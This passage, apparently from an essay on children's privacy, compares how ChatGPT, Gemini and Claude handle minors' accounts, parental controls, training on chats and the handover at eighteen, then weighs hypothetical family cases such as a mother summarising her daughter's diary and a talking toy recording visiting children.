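The model has a deeper problem. If the company loses nothing by waiting, so that δ is 1, then under the formula it should go ahead without asking Hana whenever h is smaller than b. That seems wrong, because if the company loses nothing by asking her, it should ask. The model treats her objection as a harm that a large enough benefit can outweigh, even though the benefit goes to the company and other children while the harm falls on her. It also leaves out the risk that the records will leak while the company waits, and the possibility of asking her at thirteen and again at eighteen.

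The model also doesn't account for the company changing p, the chance that Hana will object. A tutor that spent fourteen years making her fond of the company might reduce p from 0.26 to 0.05. The harm would then have to exceed 8.6 before waiting was better, so the company would appear to have a much stronger case for using her records without asking. The company should estimate p from people who grew up without its tutor.

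## Chat assistants used by families

Hana's tutor is imaginary, but many children already use general chat assistants, and parents ask the same assistants about their children. Suppose fourteen-year-old Iris has a ChatGPT account, her nine-year-old brother Leo uses Google's Gemini on a tablet, and their mother subscribes to Anthropic's Claude. As of late 2026, the three companies have quite different rules for this family.

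### Who may have an account

ChatGPT automatically puts users into ChatGPT for Teens if they give an age between 13 and 17, or if its software estimates that they are under 18. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the assistant should not use romantic language with these users, encourage them to depend on it emotionally or imply that it has feelings. These rules build on four commitments that the company adopted a few months earlier and listed in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025): put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, encourage offline support, be clear about what to expect, and "treat teens like teens", neither talking down to them nor treating them as adults.

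Leo can use Gemini only if a parent turns it on in Family Link, Google's parental-control app. Google doesn't offer Gemini to supervised accounts like his in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

Neither child may have a Claude account, because Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* sets the minimum age at eighteen. In some US states, new laws make app stores check users' ages, and Claude's mobile app blocks anyone the store has identified as a minor, even if they already have an account. Anthropic therefore has no parental controls or handover at eighteen to explain on that page. The page also doesn't explain how a locked-out sixteen-year-old could delete earlier chats. Iris can still appear in Claude's logs despite the age limit, because her mother can type Iris's problems into her own account.

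### What their mother can see

Iris's mother can link her ChatGPT account to Iris's if Iris accepts the invitation. She can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off features such as voice, image generation and memory. She can't read or delete Iris's chats. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* adds that the company's support staff can't give her a transcript either. She may get an alert if reviewers find a serious sign of self-harm or an eating disorder, or if OpenAI closes the account over conversations about violence. The alert describes the type of concern but leaves out what Iris wrote.

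OpenAI's employees may read a teenager's ChatGPT messages that her parents can't see. Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* quotes Lauren Jonas, who runs the company's work on young people and families, as saying that staff review all flagged content before alerting a parent, and aim to do so within an hour.

Iris can unlink the accounts at any time, though ChatGPT will notify her mother. The controls therefore depend on her continuing agreement, much like a research study that a child may leave. But her mother can make the link a condition of having a phone.

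Leo has less privacy. According to Google's *Family Link Disclosure for Parents of Children under 13*, his mother can sign in to his account, resetting his password if necessary, and view, export or delete its contents. Leo can also delete his past activity. If his mother deletes the whole account, she has only a limited time to restore it before his emails and photos are lost. But she may not find many Gemini chats to read, because Keep activity, the setting that saves them, isn't available to children under thirteen.

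When Leo turns thirteen, Google will email him and his mother. If he ignores the email, her supervision continues. He can move to a version for teenagers, but he needs a parent's approval to end supervision before he is eighteen. *Google Backtracks on Teen Parental Controls After Public Backlash* (Constantinescu, 2026) reports that Google changed its policy after parents objected to emails telling children they would soon be able to remove supervision themselves. In the Family Link disclosure, Google still tells parents that a thirteen-year-old can choose to go without supervision, which contradicts the current policy.

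### Training on a minor's chats

ChatGPT has a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", which lets OpenAI train on a user's chats. It is on by default for teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's, and only the parent can change it while the accounts are linked. A teenager who doesn't want their chats used can either persuade the parent to turn the setting off or unlink the accounts, which would also end the safety alerts.

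Assent usually works the other way around. Iris's refusal would normally prevent a biobank from storing her blood, even if her mother had consented. OpenAI could easily follow the same rule by letting either of them switch training off.

Google's position on young children is better but harder to establish. Android Authority's *Google Gemini is coming for your children* reported in 2025 that the company had promised not to train on the chats of children under thirteen. This fits Google's general rule for users who have the "Keep activity" setting off. Under the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, their chats are saved with the account for 72 hours and aren't used to train models unless the user sends feedback. Google may then use the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats to develop its machine-learning technologies, and keep them for up to three years.

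The help page for parents suggests that children report an inappropriate answer or mark it as a bad response. If the general feedback rule applies to Leo, he could send Google a day's chats by following this advice. Google ought to tell parents whether the rule applies to children like him.

Google left chat saving off for teenagers until they turned it on, according to a notice from March 2025. If that still applies, it is a better default than OpenAI's. Once the setting, called Keep activity, is on, Google may train on the chats, and it deletes them after eighteen months unless the user picks another period. But if a human reviewer has read a chat, Google keeps that copy for up to three years, detached from the account, and the user can't delete it.

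### The eighteenth birthday

ChatGPT will notify Iris and her mother about a week before it moves Iris to an adult account. The link between their accounts then ends, and the alerts and teen protections stop. Her other settings stay the same, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. The page doesn't mention her old chats or the memories ChatGPT has saved about her.

Taken literally, this means that if training was on when Iris was seventeen because her mother never changed the setting, it will stay on when she becomes an adult. ChatGPT may also keep using what it stored about her at fourteen. She can change both settings, but the handover, as OpenAI describes it, doesn't include a prompt to do so.

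Felix's company in Europe would have to tell him that he could withdraw his father's consent. OpenAI already writes to Iris, so it could easily use the same message to ask whether it may train on her chats and which of her saved memories she wants to keep. Her answers would be real consent, given at the age of majority. The question about memories may matter more to her. Josh Golin, who directs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Engadget that long-term memory is a large part of what makes young people attached to a chatbot. Old memories could also lead the assistant to keep treating her as anxious about a maths teacher she has long forgotten.

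ChatGPT may also get the date wrong, because it sometimes estimates the user's age. If it mistakes Iris for an adult when she is sixteen, her mother will get a warning but can't correct the error. Only Iris can verify her age, and she may not want to.

Leo can end Google's supervision without asking anyone once he turns eighteen. Google's page on supervision doesn't cover what happens to his earlier chats, but if he leaves the deletion period at eighteen months, chats from before he was about sixteen and a half will already be gone. Any instructions he has saved in Gemini remain until he deletes them. Where the feature is available, he can also ask Gemini what it knows about him and correct the answer.

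### A mother uploads her daughter's diary

Iris also keeps a paper diary. Her mother finds it, photographs sixty pages and asks an assistant to summarise them.

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rulebook for how its models should behave, forbids the assistant to answer requests for private information about people (OpenAI, 2025). But it also tells the assistant to carry out limited tasks, such as translating or summarising, on text that the user supplies, and to assume that the user has the right to share it. In one example, a user uploads a directory of former students and asks for their names and phone numbers in a spreadsheet, and refusing counts as a violation. By that reasoning, the assistant should probably summarise a diary that a user supplies.

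Under Google's privacy notice, users should upload only content they have "rights and permissions to", so Iris's mother has to judge whether she has them. Anthropic's age rule doesn't help Iris, because the person asking is an adult.

OpenAI's rules therefore protect Iris unevenly. Her mother can't see the worries Iris types into ChatGPT, and the company won't hand them over, but if Iris writes the same words in a notebook, her mother can have ChatGPT summarise them. The principles for users under eighteen don't prevent this, because they cover how the assistant treats teenagers who are using it, and in the notebook case the user is her mother.

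If Iris's mother uploaded the pages to Gemini with Keep activity on, a reviewer might read some of them. Google could then keep those pages until Iris was seventeen, even if her mother deleted the chat the same evening.

Assent practice would suggest asking Iris, who would presumably refuse. Researchers may override a child's refusal when she is refusing the only available treatment. The closest equivalent here is when a mother has found signs that her daughter is hurting herself.

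A permissive assistant would summarise all sixty pages, including who Iris likes and what she thinks of her parents. A cautious one would decline and help her mother plan a conversation with her. If her mother has described a specific danger, a better option than either is to copy OpenAI's own alerts by reporting any passage that suggests Iris is at risk and leaving out the rest. The assistant should add that finding nothing in a diary doesn't show she is safe, and that her mother should talk to her anyway.

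### A father writes about a toddler's illness

Suppose a father asks a chat assistant to write a public post about his two-year-old son's serious illness. He gives the boy's full name, diagnosis and hospital.

The October 2025 Model Spec would very likely allow this too, because the father supplies all the information. Assent practice helps little here, since a two-year-old can't have a view about publicity. His parents have to decide for him by considering what he is likely to care about later. Whelan's presumption of privacy would keep identifiable health information offline unless the benefits clearly outweighed the harm.

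When a father asks a chat assistant to write a post about his son's illness, the details it should include depend on why he is posting. If he wants advice from other parents, he needs to share the diagnosis but hardly needs to share the boy's name. If he is raising $20,000 for treatment, donors will want to know that the child is real, and the money is for the boy himself. A permissive assistant that wrote the most moving post it could, with the boy's name in the first line, would overlook these differences, as would a cautious one that refused to include any medical details.

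The assistant should therefore start with a draft that leaves out the surname and the hospital, explain why in one sentence, and put them back if the father wants them. This leaves the decision with him but may still protect many children. Many people will post the first draft they are given, and a parent at the hospital is unlikely to be thinking about what a search engine will show in 2044.

### Nora wants her mother's videos taken down

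At nineteen, Nora asks an assistant to help her get the videos removed from the family channel her mother ran in Utah. Her mother wants to keep them up.

The published rules allow the assistant to help with nearly all of this. Under the Model Spec, it should give legal information but leave definitive advice to a lawyer, so it can explain Utah's procedure and help Nora list the videos and draft her request to the platform. It should suggest that she see a lawyer before suing. It should not help her get into her mother's account to delete the videos herself, because the Model Spec forbids helping with illicit acts.

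Assent no longer applies, because Nora is an adult and can decide for herself. A permissive assistant would immediately draft a demand that threatens a lawsuit. A cautious one might suggest family counselling and point out that her mother has feelings too. The cautious response favours her mother in practice, even though it sounds neutral, because the videos stay online while Nora thinks about it. It would be especially unfair coming from an assistant that had summarised a diary for a parent without asking any questions.

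The assistant can also reasonably help Nora's mother if she asks, for instance by drafting an honest reason for refusing. In both conversations, it could mention that Nora's mother may keep the recordings at home.

### Whether an assistant should second-guess parents

The case for deferring to parents is strong. They are legally responsible for their children and have to act in an emergency. Iris's mother knows whether her daughter exaggerates when she writes, while an assistant has only what one person has typed. Parents may also need to know about dangers that the companies' alerts miss. OpenAI's list of reasons for an alert doesn't include an adult grooming a teenager for abuse.

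Many people would add that an assistant should not police families. If it overrules parents, a company's staff are in effect applying their own views on child-rearing to millions of homes. It would also make mistakes, such as refusing to summarise a forty-year-old woman's own teenage diary, which would rightly annoy her. And a mother who was refused a summary of her child's diary could claim that the diary was her own.

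OpenAI allows such tasks on the grounds that transforming a text someone already has adds very little risk. This supports the objection, since Iris's mother could read the diary herself.

Iris's mother could read the sixty handwritten pages herself, but that would take time, and she might feel ashamed and stop by page three. An assistant can summarise Iris's writing quickly enough for her mother to check it every week. The summary also creates a new record of Iris's private thoughts on a company's computers, which her mother's reading would not.

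The complaint about "policing" would be fair if the assistant lectured Iris's mother, contacted Iris behind her mother's back or reported her mother to the authorities for reading a diary. But a friend who says "I'd rather not read that, but what are you worried about?" isn't policing anyone, and the assistant can respond the same way. It should ask in order to help, since the Model Spec discourages questions that serve only to decide whether to refuse.

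Safety justifies telling parents less than they sometimes think. It is a reason to tell Iris's mother that her daughter has written about suicide, but not that she has a crush. Safety can also be a reason to withhold information. If Iris's father uploads the diary and it describes him hitting her, a full summary would warn him about what she might tell other people.

It seems best to defer readily to parents on limits that have no lasting effects. If quiet hours are too strict, Iris loses some evenings, and she can set her own hours when she is eighteen. But her mother can't unread the diary, and the father's post may still be online when his son applies for a job. A parent's wishes should also count for more with Leo than with Iris, for the same reasons that Hana's own preferences should count for more each year.

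### Wearables and toys

All these settings protect account holders, but an assistant built into glasses or a toy also captures children without accounts. Google's privacy notice covers Gemini on Android XR, its software for headsets and smart glasses. In it, Google asks users to get permission before recording people in a live conversation with Gemini.

Suppose a guest's father wears such glasses to Leo's tenth birthday party and starts a live conversation to ask how to get icing out of a carpet, while eleven children shout in the background. He is unlikely to ask their parents' permission first. If he has Keep activity turned on, Google saves the transcript and may train on it, but it uses the audio or video to improve its services only if he has allowed that. The children have no activity page where they could delete the recording, so only he can remove it, and he has probably forgotten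 it exists.

Gemini can record without anyone deciding to, when a noise that resembles "Hey Google" switches it on by mistake. Google uses transcripts of these recordings to reduce such mistakes.

Toys are harder still, because young children talk to them in confidence. Google advises parents to explain that Gemini isn't a person to confide in, but a five-year-old may well tell a talking bear what she wouldn't tell an adult. If the manufacturer lets her parents read the transcripts, they can find out what she confided. Parents of a five-year-old have a better claim to know than Iris's mother does, but the bear should still never promise to keep a secret.

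A friend who comes to play raises the same problem as the party guests. COPPA consent doesn't solve it, because the toy company would normally have consent only from the parents of the child who owns the bear. The company could program the bear to ignore voices it doesn't recognise, but the bear would then have to analyse every visitor's voice, which some of their parents would like even less.

A simpler solution is to process speech inside the bear and delete the audio at once, so that the toy keeps no data from visitors. The bear would then be unable to draw on earlier conversations, which would disappoint some children. Parents could partly make up for this by entering a few facts for it to store, such as the child's name and favourite animal.
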